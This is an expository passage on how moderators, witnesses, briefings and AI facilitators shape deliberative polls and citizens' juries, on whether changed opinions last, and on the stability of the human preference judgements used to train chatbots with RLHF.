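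Comparing groups can't detect an influence that all of them share. If every facilitator favours the reserve, or every group reads the same briefing slanted towards it, all the averages will rise together. To measure the effect of a briefing or witness panel, organisers have to give different versions to different people.

### Leaders in São Tomé and moderators at Yale

Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2011), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, studied a national consultation on economic priorities and the use of oil revenue in São Tomé and Príncipe, a small island state off Central Africa. Civil society leaders and public officials were randomly assigned to lead the groups, and some led more than one. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, report that differences between leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes, and that opinions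 moved towards the leaders' own preferences.

The researchers recorded the leaders' preferences a week after the discussions, so the groups might have influenced their leaders. Spada and Vreeland think this is unlikely because the leaders would have had to be both highly influential and highly malleable. But malleable leaders would come to agree with their groups even if the leaders had no influence. The resemblance between groups with the same leader is better evidence that leaders influenced their groups, though a raw share of a third means little until we know how large a share chance would produce.

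Humphreys and his co-authors also distinguished three ways a leader could affect the result. Leaders could persuade participants, participants could hide views they thought the leader would dislike, or leaders could misreport what the group thought. Only persuasion changes anyone's preference. A confidential questionnaire would avoid most of the errors that the other two introduce into the record.

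Spada and Vreeland tested persuasion by moderators in 2007, with 107 Yale students who were choosing the requirements for their politics course. The students did not know they were in an experiment, and the majority's decision was binding. They met in 24 groups of four to six, discussed the writing requirement for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot, then did the same for the exam. Each group's moderator read three short statements from a script, at the start, middle and end. Some scripts were neutral and others argued for one of the two options. Moderators with an opinion also nodded or shook their heads while students spoke.

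With a neutral moderator, 83% of students voted for three short papers over one short paper and a long one, compared with about 97% when the moderator argued for the short papers and 62.5% when the moderator argued against them. For the exam, 94% preferred a midterm and a final to a single cumulative exam under a neutral moderator, and about 74% did when the moderator argued for the cumulative exam. The moderators had complained that the script paralysed them, but arguing for the less popular option seems to have changed about one vote in five. The majority chose the same option under every script, but a shift of that size would have decided the vote in an evenly divided class.

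The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the analysis treated the students as independent even though each script applied to a whole group that had just talked together. If differences between groups accounted for 20% of the variation in votes, the 107 students would provide as much information as about 63 independent people (107 / 1.7). The effect of arguing against the short papers would then just miss statistical significance in the simplest analysis, where its t-statistic would fall from 2.50 to about 1.9, but it would remain significant in the analysis that allowed for students' initial preferences.

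The script also combined an endorsement with an argument. Students may have deferred to a graduate student, or they may have been persuaded by a good reason that another participant could have given. Spada and Vreeland cite a 2012 laboratory experiment by Park in which moderators with more expertise had more influence, so deference may be part of the explanation. If it is, expert witnesses should have even more influence than moderators.

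Moderators can affect answers without expressing an opinion. At Yale, the researchers randomly gave some groups a strict rule that limited each turn to a minute and let nobody speak twice until everyone had spoken once. In the first discussion, the rule raised the vote for the less popular option by 17 percentage points, regardless of the moderator's script. It had no significant effect in the second discussion, where hardly anyone initially held the minority view. In a 2009 study, Farrar and co-authors found no robust difference in policy views between groups with active moderators and groups with passive ones. None of the moderators in that study gave an opinion.

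Outside experiments, moderators often have more at stake and fewer limits on what they can do. One of the two Yale researchers had attended weekly budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help decide public spending, and saw moderators interrupt, shout, manipulate the agenda and threaten participants.

### A film and a two-day event in Tanzania

A large experiment in Tanzania separated the effect of a briefing from that of the event that followed it. For *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) interviewed 2,001 adults across the country about what the government should do with newly discovered natural gas. They randomly chose about 700 people to watch a half-hour film on the arguments for and against various policies. They then randomly invited 401 of these people to a two-day deliberative poll in Dar es Salaam, which 370 attended.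 Some weeks later they tried to interview everyone again by phone and reached 93%.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how far each group's final answers were from those of people who received neither the film nor an invitation.

| | Film only | Film and event |
|---|---|---|
| Support for exporting gas over cheap energy at home | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | 0.01 | −0.04 |
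| Support for paying the revenue out as cash | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for social services over infrastructure | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Knowledge about the gas | 0.13 | 0.33 |

People learned something from the film, but none of their policy views changed detectably. Similarly, in New Haven, reading and talking at home gave people's rankings much less shared structure than the formal sessions did.

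Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation itself caused the changes, but their comparison can't isolate the effect of discussion. As in New Haven, participants also questioned experts, and they had two days to think about gas instead of half an hour. A third group that watched the experts but never met in small groups would have separated the effect of discussion from that of hearing the experts.

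The researchers also assigned facilitators to groups at random, asked them beforehand for their own views on gas policy, and told them to stay mostly passive and never give an opinion. When a facilitator's view was one unit higher on the study's standardised scale, participants' later answers were only 0.02 units higher, with a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.07. That rules out an influence anywhere near the size of the one reported from São Tomé. But each facilitator led only one session on each topic, so the researchers could not compare different groups with the same leader, as Humphreys and his co-authors did.

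To check for hidden opinions and misreporting, they also asked facilitators and independent note-takers to summarise each group's mood. They describe no relation between these summaries and the facilitators' views. But in their published figures, one of the two sets leans significantly away from the facilitators' views, and the labels conflict with the text about which set it is. The main results come from participants' own confidential answers, so they don't depend on these summaries.

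The safeguards in the later study may explain the difference between São Tomé and Tanzania, but the comparison can't show whether they do or which of them mattered. The Tanzanian organisers told facilitators to stay passive, asked for no group verdict and collected answers privately. They used these measures all at once, in a different country and with different facilitators. An experiment could test the measures separately by letting some facilitators give opinions or requiring some groups to agree.

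### The same witnesses for everyone

In a deliberative poll, every small group hears the same experts. If the experts in Dar es Salaam had all opposed cash payments, all 25 groups would have moved against the payments together, and comparing the groups would not have shown the experts' influence.

The direction of the changes gives a partial check on whether participants simply deferred to authority. Professional economists generally thought that Tanzania would gain from exporting its gas, and participants moved towards that view. But standard economic advice also favoured saving much of the revenue, and participants began in favour of spending it and did not move. They also ended up further from the Tanzanian officials, academics and other elites whom the researchers polled separately, who were less keen on exports than the public was. Blanket deference therefore seems unlikely, but a different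 panel might still have moved people differently on any one of the questions.

The order in which people hear witnesses may matter too. In the Patriot Act experiment, people with weak opinions tended to follow whichever argument they had read last, while those with strong opinions held on to the first. Members of a citizens' jury on an unfamiliar subject are more like the people with weak opinions, so the side that speaks last may have an advantage. Over several days of evidence, though, jurors may settle on a view early and then resist later witnesses. Organisers could test this by running two juries with the same witnesses in opposite orders.

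The choice of witnesses is harder to test because there is no neutral panel to compare with. Suppose one jury on a goose reserve hears two ecologists and one farmer, while another hears two farmers and one ecologist. If both support the reserve, the verdict probably does not depend on the balance of the panel. If they disagree, at least one verdict reflects the organisers' choice of witnesses, but the disagreement does not show which panel was fairer.

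### Automated moderators

Software can give every group the same facilitator. On Stanford University's online platform, an automated moderator keeps a visible queue of speakers, limits each turn to 45 seconds and lets the group vote to move on to the next item. At the end, each group of about 5 to 12 people drafts and ranks questions for experts. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed two polls run on the platform with Meta. The poll on virtual worlds had 6,342 respondents from 32 countries, and the poll on generative AI had 1,529. In both, a control group answered the surveys but did not deliberate.

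The researchers measured how much deliberation changed the way people ranked relative to one another, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the order stays the same. If Ann moves from 3 to 5 on a ten-point scale and Ben from 6 to 7, their order is unchanged, but if Ann moves to 8, it reverses. The correlation between the two surveys was lower among people who deliberated than in the control group on 97% of the questions in the first poll and 93% in the second. The control group's answers also moved closer together when the researchers surveyed it again, while the deliberators' answers converged on some issues and spread out on others.

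Goyal and colleagues see the reordering as a sign that people reconsidered their views rather than just drifting towards the average. But Ann and Ben could also swap places without either thinking hard about the issue, if one room pulled Ann up and another pulled Ben down. In a third event on the platform, with 617 participants in 116 rooms, opinion moved further towards a proposal in rooms where people voiced more support for it. The link was stronger when speakers gave reasons and slightly weaker among people who hadn't spoken on the topic. These are correlations, not experimental results, but they suggest that rooms can affect opinion differently even when the moderator is uniform.

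Moderators based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can join the conversation, so they have more scope to influence it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real donations worth $7,200 among nine charities. Each group held three five-minute typed discussions, each about three of the charities, and everyone gave a private allocation before and after each discussion. The first study compared facilitators built on three different models, all given the same simple instructions. The second compared two styles of facilitation with no facilitator.

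The facilitators did not significantly improve agreement, even though the second study had an 80% chance of detecting a small effect. They did shift the share that went to certain charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, or £5.50 of a £100 budget. That figure comes from an exploratory analysis and is the largest shift across nine charities and several facilitators, so it is likely to overstate the typical one. Newer, more capable models may steer people more or less than these facilitators did.

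Participants preferred having a facilitator, mostly because it felt more inclusive, although neither surveys nor transcripts showed more equal participation. They also trusted the process more in the conditions where facilitators influenced the outcome. Participants' satisfaction is therefore not reliable evidence that a facilitator was neutral. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes the same pattern in recent live trials, where facilitation rarely improved consensus but remained popular.

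These models can also raise arguments that a group has missed, which might help like-minded groups. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, on whether hospitals and doctors should use AI. In some of the ten-minute discussions, a bot added missing arguments after two, five and eight minutes. The range of arguments widened even when participants knew that the bot was an AI. But the bot's designers have to decide which arguments count as missing, which gives them some of the power that organisers have when they choose witnesses.

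An AI can also influence people before they meet. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants reflected with an AI's guidance before a group discussion. During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank by an average of 0.56 points in the AI-guided condition, 0.45 among people who had done a fixed version of the exercise, and 0.37 in the third condition. Each reduction was statistically significant, but that does not show that the three differ from each other. Overall opinion change was the same in all three conditions, and the researchers infer that the AI did not systematically steer people. The charity experiment gives reason for caution about that inference, because its overall measure of agreement stayed the same while particular allocations moved. Systems that write a group's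 joint statement can also shift the balance of views. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that one such system gave minorities more than their proportional weight after participants had criticised its drafts.

### Vetted briefings and parallel juries

Organisers try to keep briefings fair by having people with opposing interests approve them. In Tanzania, the panel that approved the script of a briefing film included researchers, industry representatives, civil society leaders, officials and politicians from all three major parties. The film did not change average views on any of the policies, as one would hope of a balanced briefing, but a film that viewers mostly ignored would have had the same result. A better test would give some people the vetted version and others a version written by one side. Approval by opposing sides also can't stop a briefing from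 omitting something that all of them would rather leave out.

Organisers can also run parallel juries, which are separate juries on the same question. If these have the same briefing and witnesses, comparing them shows how much the result depends on who took part. To study the effect of the witnesses, organisers need at least two juries for each witness panel. Juries can disagree even after seeing identical evidence, as the mock juries did over damages, so with only one jury per panel, organisers couldn't tell whether a disagreement came from the panels or from ordinary variation between juries.

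Agreement between two juries is also weak evidence. Two juries that each tossed a coin to choose between two options would agree half the time, and five would all agree one time in 16. When the public leans heavily one way, juries will usually agree whatever the organisers do. In the Yale experiment, a majority favoured short papers in every version, but support was about 35 percentage points higher when the moderator argued for them than when the moderator argued against. Comparing only the verdicts would have hidden this effect. Parallel juries are therefore much more informative if organisers also record each juror's private answer before and after the discussion.

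## Whether changed views last

Private answers before and after a jury show what the event changed, but not whether the change lasts. To measure that, researchers ask for people's views before the event, at the end of it, and again months later. The last two rounds serve as a test–retest check on the views that deliberation changed.

After the event, people may keep their new views, return to their old ones, or change them again as circumstances change. A person may also seem to revert because their answer at the end of the event was a slip, but such slips mostly cancel out in the averages that follow-ups usually report.

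### Following people who stayed at home

Researchers can't tell these outcomes apart by following only the participants. They also need people who did not deliberate, surveyed before the event and again at the same later date. Then:

lasting effect = participants' change since before the event − comparison group's change over the same period

The table shows invented average ratings of a goose reserve.

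| What happened | Participants before, after and a year later | Comparison group before and a year later | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new view held | 5, 7, 7 | 5, 5 | 2 |
| The new view faded | 5, 7, 5 | 5, 5 | 0 |
| Good news about geese won everyone over | 5, 7, 7 | 5, 7 | 0 |
| Bad news about geese put everyone off | 5, 7, 5 | 5, 3 | 2 |

The first and third rows have the same participant ratings, as do the second and fourth. Without the comparison group, a researcher would draw the wrong conclusions from the third and fourth rows.

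### A Hungarian town after fourteen months

Most of these rows have real examples in a deliberative poll on unemployment and European integration held in Kaposvár, Hungary, in June 2008. In *Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event*, Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer (2015) compared 90 of the 108 participants with 96 people who had shown interest but did not attend. They interviewed both groups again in August 2009.

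| Question | Participants before, after and 14 months later | Control group over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| The government has a duty to provide jobs for everyone | 38%, 17%, 43% | Little change |
| Everyone in need should receive allowances | 53%, 80%, 59% | Little change |
| The government should spend more, even if taxes rise | 28%, 34%, 42% | Rose significantly |
| Share of taxes that the EU should distribute | 10%, 23%, 19% | 15% to 16% |

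Participants' views on jobs and allowances returned roughly to where they began. Their change in views on spending seems to have held and even strengthened, but the control group moved the same way, so something that affected everybody, such as the financial crisis, probably caused it. Only the change in views on EU taxes looks like a lasting effect of deliberation. The share rose by nine points among participants and by one point in the control group, a difference of eight.

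On another question, participants' support for making the market as open as possible rose at the event, then returned to about where it started. The control group's support fell significantly over the same period. Lengyel and colleagues suggest that the event prevented a similar drop among participants, as in the last row of the invented table.

Of the 20 policy questions, six showed a change that faded, three a change that lasted, three a change that appeared only later, and eight no clear change. The researchers attribute lasting changes on two questions, EU taxes and the open market, to the event. They counted results as significant at the lenient 10% level, at which 20 questions would produce about two false positives by chance. The participants' change on EU taxes met a much stricter threshold, but the control group was not randomly assigned and started from a higher figure.

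Lengyel and colleagues also added up how far each person's answers had moved, in either direction, between the first survey and the last. The total for people who attended the weekend of discussion was about 3% smaller than the control group's, a difference well within chance. Such comparisons of individuals are rare, but this one starts from the answers people gave before the event, so it includes whatever the event changed. Measuring participants' movement from the end of the event would have tested stability better, and the surveys collected the answers needed to do it.

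Participants who changed their answers most at the event were also furthest from their first answers a year later. This does not by itself show that their new views lasted, because both changes are measured from the same first answer. Someone who misread the first questionnaire would seem to have changed a lot by the end of the weekend and just as much a year later.

### America in One Room after ten months

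The largest follow-up was of America in One Room, the weekend in Dallas where Democrats' and Republicans' views moved closer together. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of the participants and the control group in July 2020, in October 2020 and after that year's presidential election. Only the July survey repeated the policy questions, so the study can trace policy views for ten months and voting for more than a year.

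*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects* averages each person's answers on the 26 most divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table gives the paper's average scores for participants and the share of the weekend's shift that remained in July.

| Issue | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later | Share of shift remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
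| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 92% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

On these figures alone, a third of the overall shift survived, and that remaining shift is statistically significant. But when Fishkin and colleagues allowed for the control group's changes over the same ten months, the lasting effects on policy views appeared to "wash out". Health care appears to be an exception in the table, but a pandemic began during those months and may have changed the views of people who never went to Dallas. Participants' warmer feelings towards the other party also faded.

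Dropout was modest. About 6% of participants and 8% of the control group had dropped out by July, and 11% and 16% by October. At each survey, the researchers checked how the people still answering in the two groups had differed at the start. These differences hardly changed from one survey to the next, so dropout is unlikely to explain the results.

However, the two groups already differed before the weekend. Participants were better educated, and their average policy score was 0.33 points more liberal than the control group's, a larger difference than the 0.27 points by which the weekend moved them. This matters little for the policy results, which compare changes, but more for the voting results. In October, 59.5% of participants planned to vote for Joe Biden, compared with 44.6% of the control group, and Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among participants and by 4 in the control group.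 Some of that gap probably existed before the Dallas weekend.

Fishkin and colleagues tried to adjust for the differences statistically. They estimate that the change in policy scores over the weekend raised the probability of voting for Biden by about two percentage points, or six among people whose scores started in the middle of the range. Even if that estimate is right, the change in scores accounts for a small part of the 15-point difference in Biden's support.

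### Knowledge and interest

Fishkin and colleagues found more lasting effects on interest in politics than on policy views. In the follow-ups, participants were more likely than the control group to say they were following the campaign closely and that their political opinions were worth listening to. More of them also knew which party controlled each house of Congress. They probably learned this by paying more attention to the news after the weekend in Dallas, since their scores on these questions were no higher at the end of the weekend than before it.

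The researchers call this a "civic awakening" and compare it to serving on a trial jury. Gastil, Deess and Weiser found in 2002 that people who served on a jury that reached a verdict became more likely to vote. A verdict on one defendant has little bearing on later elections, so if anything carried over, it must have been the experience of deliberating.

The evidence from Kaposvár is less encouraging. Straight after the event, 75% of participants said it had made them more motivated to take part in public debate, but a year later they rated this effect significantly lower and gave more weight to the payment as a reason for having come. Participants did better on questions about legal rules and local industry and kept most of the gain. But the control group also learned, mainly figures such as the unemployment rate, and after a year the two groups' overall knowledge did not differ significantly.

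Lasting interest in politics doesn't imply stable policy preferences, and may even make them less stable, since someone who follows the news closely has more occasions to change her mind than someone who ignores it. Interest could still make her choices more consistent with her views. In the American follow-up, policy scores predicted votes more strongly among participants than in the control group. The difference between the groups was largest with the scores from July, by which time most of the weekend's shift had disappeared, and smallest with the scores from the end of the weekend. Participants may therefore have voted more on the views they returned to than on the ones they formed in Dallas, although July was also the closest of the three surveys to the election.

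### Crime, the euro and breast cancer screening

The first deliberative poll brought 301 people to Manchester in April 1994 to discuss crime. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, in *Considered Opinions*, report significant changes in the average answer to 35 of 52 questions. On a five-point scale, support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19. Average support for the death penalty did not change, even though only 58% of participants gave the same answer both times.

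Hough and Park (2002), in *How Malleable Are Attitudes to Crime and Punishment?*, also found that participants became less punitive on many but not all questions. Other criminologists have since cited their work as evidence that the change lasted for many months. If it did, the crime poll changed policy views more durably than the later events in Kaposvár and Dallas. But the poll had no randomly assigned control group, so the change may reflect a wider shift in public opinion over the same months.

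An ordinary survey about punishment gives a rough idea of how much views change without deliberation. According to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge PhD student publishes study public preferences towards punishment*, researchers asked people to choose sentences for various crimes and asked the same people again a year later. Individuals rarely gave the same answers, but the averages barely changed. If averages on this subject are usually so steady, random drift is unlikely to explain a lasting fall in support for prison, though a change in the news still could.

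In Denmark, 364 citizens met in August 2000 to discuss whether the country should adopt the euro, the subject of a national referendum. Hansen and Normann Andersen (2007), in *How deliberation makes better citizens*, report considerable changes of opinion. Lengyel and colleagues, citing an earlier account of the follow-up, say that participants later "reverted somewhat" towards their original positions but still knew more than at the start. This is a milder version of the result in Kaposvár.

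*Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening* (Jensen, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing whether deliberation makes individuals' answers more stable. Participants received information online and then deliberated, and the researchers surveyed them several times. Answers correlated more strongly between later surveys than between the first two, which the researchers interpret as greater stability.

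The correlation could also have risen because people stopped learning new things, without their views becoming any steadier. Suppose that two answers given without any new information would correlate at 0.65. If people learn different things between the first two surveys, their answers will shift by different amounts, and the correlation might fall to 0.50. Once the learning stops, it could return to 0.65. The later correlations show greater stability only if they are higher than those among similar people who answered repeatedly without information or discussion.

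Researchers know even less about whether money values last, because they have seldom followed up with participants after valuation workshops like the goose study's.

### Two readings of fading

When a changed view fades, it may be because the setting produced it. Participants in Dallas had moderators, balanced briefings and polite company from the other party, and without these they may have gone back to what they really thought. Alternatively, the deliberated view may have been better, and people lost it as they forgot the facts or went back to hearing one side.

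Fishkin and colleagues favour the second reading. They point out that participants went home to an unusually bitter campaign, and argue that fading does not undermine deliberation as a way of consulting the public, because what matters is what people think while the issues are fresh and they have engaged with the competing arguments. This is reasonable if the deliberated view was better, but a view that came from a slanted panel of witnesses would also be fresh at the end of the weekend, so freshness can't show which reading is right. Officials may also need support that lasts, since participants who backed a ten-year tax for geese on Sunday might oppose it by the time the second tax bill arrives.

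Forgetting does not seem to be the main reason changed opinions fade. In Denmark and Kaposvár, participants kept some of what they had learned while their opinions moved back. Lengyel and colleagues also found no significant link between how much participants learned and how much their opinions changed. But friends or politicians can persuade people to return to their earlier views even if they remember the facts, so these results count only against the version of the second reading in which forgetting causes the fading.

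How quickly changed views fade would be better evidence of why they fade. If the setting produced a view, that view should weaken within days of people leaving, whereas a campaign would take longer to wear it down. Researchers could survey participants after a week, a month and a year, but they would have to question different people each time, because repeated surveys might remind people of their earlier answers.

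Organisers could also resend the original briefing to a random half of the participants just before the follow-up, and send it to some people who had never attended. Suppose support for a goose reserve rose from 50% to 70% at the event, and a year later was 54% among participants who were not sent the briefing again and 66% among those who reread it. If reading the briefing raised support among people who had never attended only from 50% to 53%, then the event had a lasting effect that a reminder could revive. If instead the participants who reread it were also at 54%, the changed view probably depended on the people in the room, and organisers could check by reconvening some participants with different moderators and witnesses.

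## Collecting human feedback for AI after reflection or discussion

Companies that build chatbots also depend on stated preferences, and they mostly use people's first judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, the developer shows a person two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any answer. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. If people's choices are noisy, the chatbot can learn some of the noise.

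### One judgement per person

Reward models usually assume that people choose the higher-scoring answer more often as the gap in scores grows. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

If A scores one point more than B, people choose A 73% of the time. That could mean that 73% of people always prefer A, or that everybody prefers A but picks B 27% of the time. A developer who asks each person once can't tell which. If asked again, everyone would repeat their choice in the first case, but only 61% would in the second (0.73² + 0.27²). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the standard model assumes everyone shares one underlying preference and so treats all disagreement as the second case.

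Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, list three assumptions behind this practice: the person has a preference between the answers, the task captures it, and combining many judgements recovers the truth where people disagree. Researchers have often questioned the last assumption, since people's values differ, but they have paid much less attention to whether each judgement reflects a preference at all.

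Treating one quick judgement as a preference is cheap, and it is reasonable when one answer is plainly better. Developers also have few chances to notice when it fails, because most widely used datasets don't include the same person's judgement of the same answer twice. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, three to five people independently judged each pair of answers and gave a reason in a sentence or two. The researchers then left out pairs on which the judgements differed widely. This checks whether people agree with each other, but not whether each person would give the same judgement later. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers which found that most methods sections gave no figures even for agreement between the people making the judgements.

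### Kidney patients, asked about again and again

Some of the most detailed evidence on whether people repeat their answers comes from the kind of moral choices that researchers want AI systems to help with. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. The larger of the paper's two studies analysed answers from 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the 60 cases in each session appeared twice, with the patients and features in a new order.

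People chose their usual patient more than 99% of the time in three cases where nearly everyone agreed. In three controversial cases, they departed from their usual choice between 12% and 14% of the time. The range for controversial cases across both studies was around 10% to 18%. Only five of the 52 people chose the same patient every time in all six cases.

This measure makes people's choices look more stable than an ordinary retest would. Someone who picks her usual patient 86% of the time would give different answers on two occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The measure also overstates stability for people who answer only a few times, because whichever patient they chose more often counts as the usual one. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would score 59% on average after 20 answers and 66% after six.

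People tended to take longer when they departed from their usual choice. On the controversial cases, these answers took 11 to 14 seconds on average, compared with 9 to 10 seconds for the others. People were also less consistent when their other choices suggested that they gave the two patients similar priority. A close decision can make a person both slow and inconsistent, and the researchers did not vary how long people had to think, so these results don't show that thinking makes people's choices less stable. Careless clicks are an unlikely cause of the inconsistency, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of trials.

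Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with more people and eight features per patient. The 404 people they analysed, who each completed three to five sessions, departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case, and least often in cases with few trade-offs. These rates probably understate the instability in the population, because another 823 people passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions, and those who stayed may have been more careful.

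### Chatbot answers, rated again

Judging a chatbot's answer is closer to what RLHF annotators do, and people's repeated judgments there look no steadier. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to choose between pairs of answers that used a chatbot's memory of them differently, then asked ten of them again three days later. Those ten preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59%, not far above chance, when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance. The researchers dropped the slight preferences when they tested their models.

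Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot answers. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical prompt and answer differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them by likely cause:

- In 57%, such as the greeting, the content gave people no basis for a preference.
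- In 32%, people seemed to weigh different considerations each time. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced once and evasive the other time.
- In 9%, people seemed to have misread the task.
- In the one remaining case, the person seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

These percentages can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected cases with large gaps. The scores may also depend on which other answers a person had just seen, so the same greeting could seem better after a bad answer than after a good one. This would still be a problem for a reward model trained as if the score depended only on the greeting.

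Small changes in wording can also change people's ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, when the same person scored two prompts with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

### Telling real change from noise

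Suppose a woman favours the younger kidney patient in one session and the one who has waited longer in the next. She may have changed her mind, or the choice may be so close that she could go either way. To tell these apart, Keswani and colleagues used two measures. The first was how often each participant chose differently from usual on the repeated cases. The second came from a statistical model of the participant's 60 choices in each session, which estimated how much weight they gave each feature. If the models from different sessions predicted different decisions, the participant's way of deciding had probably changed. The researchers split participants at the median on each measure.

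| Answers to repeated cases | Way of deciding | People | What the models showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | They relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | The same, but they began by weighing more features |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | They weighed many features, in much the same way each time |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | They weighed many features, and the weights kept changing |

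Developers should handle each pattern differently, and several have more than one explanation. The people who came to rely on one feature may have worked out what mattered most to them, and if so, a developer should train on their later choices. If they had instead grown tired of comparing eight features, their earlier choices are better. People who wavered on particular cases but kept the same weights probably faced close calls, so a developer can average their answers or record that they are nearly indifferent. People whose weights kept changing may not have formed a preference yet, and the developer would need to keep asking or help them think.

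Keswani and colleagues concluded that choices alone can't identify the right explanation, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. The timing of changes might also help separate tiredness from learning. According to the appendices of *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), sessions took about 22 minutes and were about 45 hours apart. Tiredness should ease between sessions, whereas anything people learned should carry over. If people went back to weighing many features at the start of each session and weighed fewer by the end, that would suggest tiredness. Boredom with the whole study could still look like learning, because it could also carry over between sessions.

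The researchers also trained models to predict each person's choices. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because if someone departs from her usual choice a fifth of the time, even a model that knew her preference perfectly would mispredict a fifth of her answers. But errors for the least steady group also mostly grew as more time passed after training, which suggests that some of their preferences actually changed.

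A common way to handle noise is to give each annotator a reliability parameter, β, which multiplies the difference between the two answers' scores. Someone with a β of 0 chooses at random, and someone with a high β nearly always picks the answer with the higher score. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses a related method that estimates the true preference and each annotator's accuracy together, repeating until the estimates settle. Without repeated questions, such a method has to judge accuracy largely by whether a person agrees with the others. Someone who prefers short answers every time, when most people prefer long ones, would look unreliable, although a retest would show that she is among the most reliable people in the dataset.

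Removing inconsistent people can also distort the result. In PluriHarms, people with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the rest, and filtering out highly inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues think that instability pushes ratings towards leniency. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency may favour people who see harm everywhere. Having both groups re-rate the same prompts after reflection would help decide between these explanations. If the inconsistent people's ratings rose towards the others', the filter was probably removing noise.

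### Whether reasons explain the changes

If people change moral judgements because they have found better reasons, the changes should last. Rehren (2020) tested this with 241 people in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a Duke University thesis. They read six dilemmas in which killing one person would save others, and rated on a seven-point scale whether someone should do it. They answered three times, about a week apart. On average, 14% of judgements crossed to the opposite side of the scale between the first two surveys, and 12% between the last two.

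Most changes did not last. On average, a one-point change in one week went with a 0.39-point change in the opposite direction in the other week. This figure would be 0.5 if all the changes were noise, because an unusually high answer in the middle survey produces both a rise before it and a fall after it. It would be zero if all the changes lasted and were unrelated. By a rough calculation, noise accounts for nearly 80% of the variation in the changes (0.39 / 0.5). The same calculation gives about 64% for another dataset that Rehren analysed, in which people answered a questionnaire about moral values at intervals of a year or more. The lower figure makes sense, since people had more time to change their minds.

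People who reversed a judgement once were also much more likely to reverse it again, and those who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to change. Rehren concluded that reasons do not easily explain the changes. That seems right for changes people make on their own. But nobody gave these participants a new argument or asked them to discuss the dilemmas, so the result is weak evidence about whether a change made after a good discussion would last.

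### Annotators who discuss their disagreements

A few projects have asked annotators to discuss their disagreements. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), people who had given different ratings to comments such as "Look it up on google yourself. You are an adult. lol." met in an online chat to settle the disagreement and write a guideline that would prevent similar ones. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators did a first round of labelling, then reviewed the majority's labels alone and flagged those they disagreed with. They discussed the flagged items with others who spoke the same language, usually reached a consensus, and recorded "No consensus" when they couldn't.

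Discussion can reveal that people interpret a question differently, which a retest would miss. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators judging which answer is more helpful, where one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each could give identical ratings for months, and the developer would mistake their different readings of the question for different values. A short conversation would reveal the difference. Similarly, a survey about geese could reveal different readings by asking people separately about their own benefit and a fair tax.

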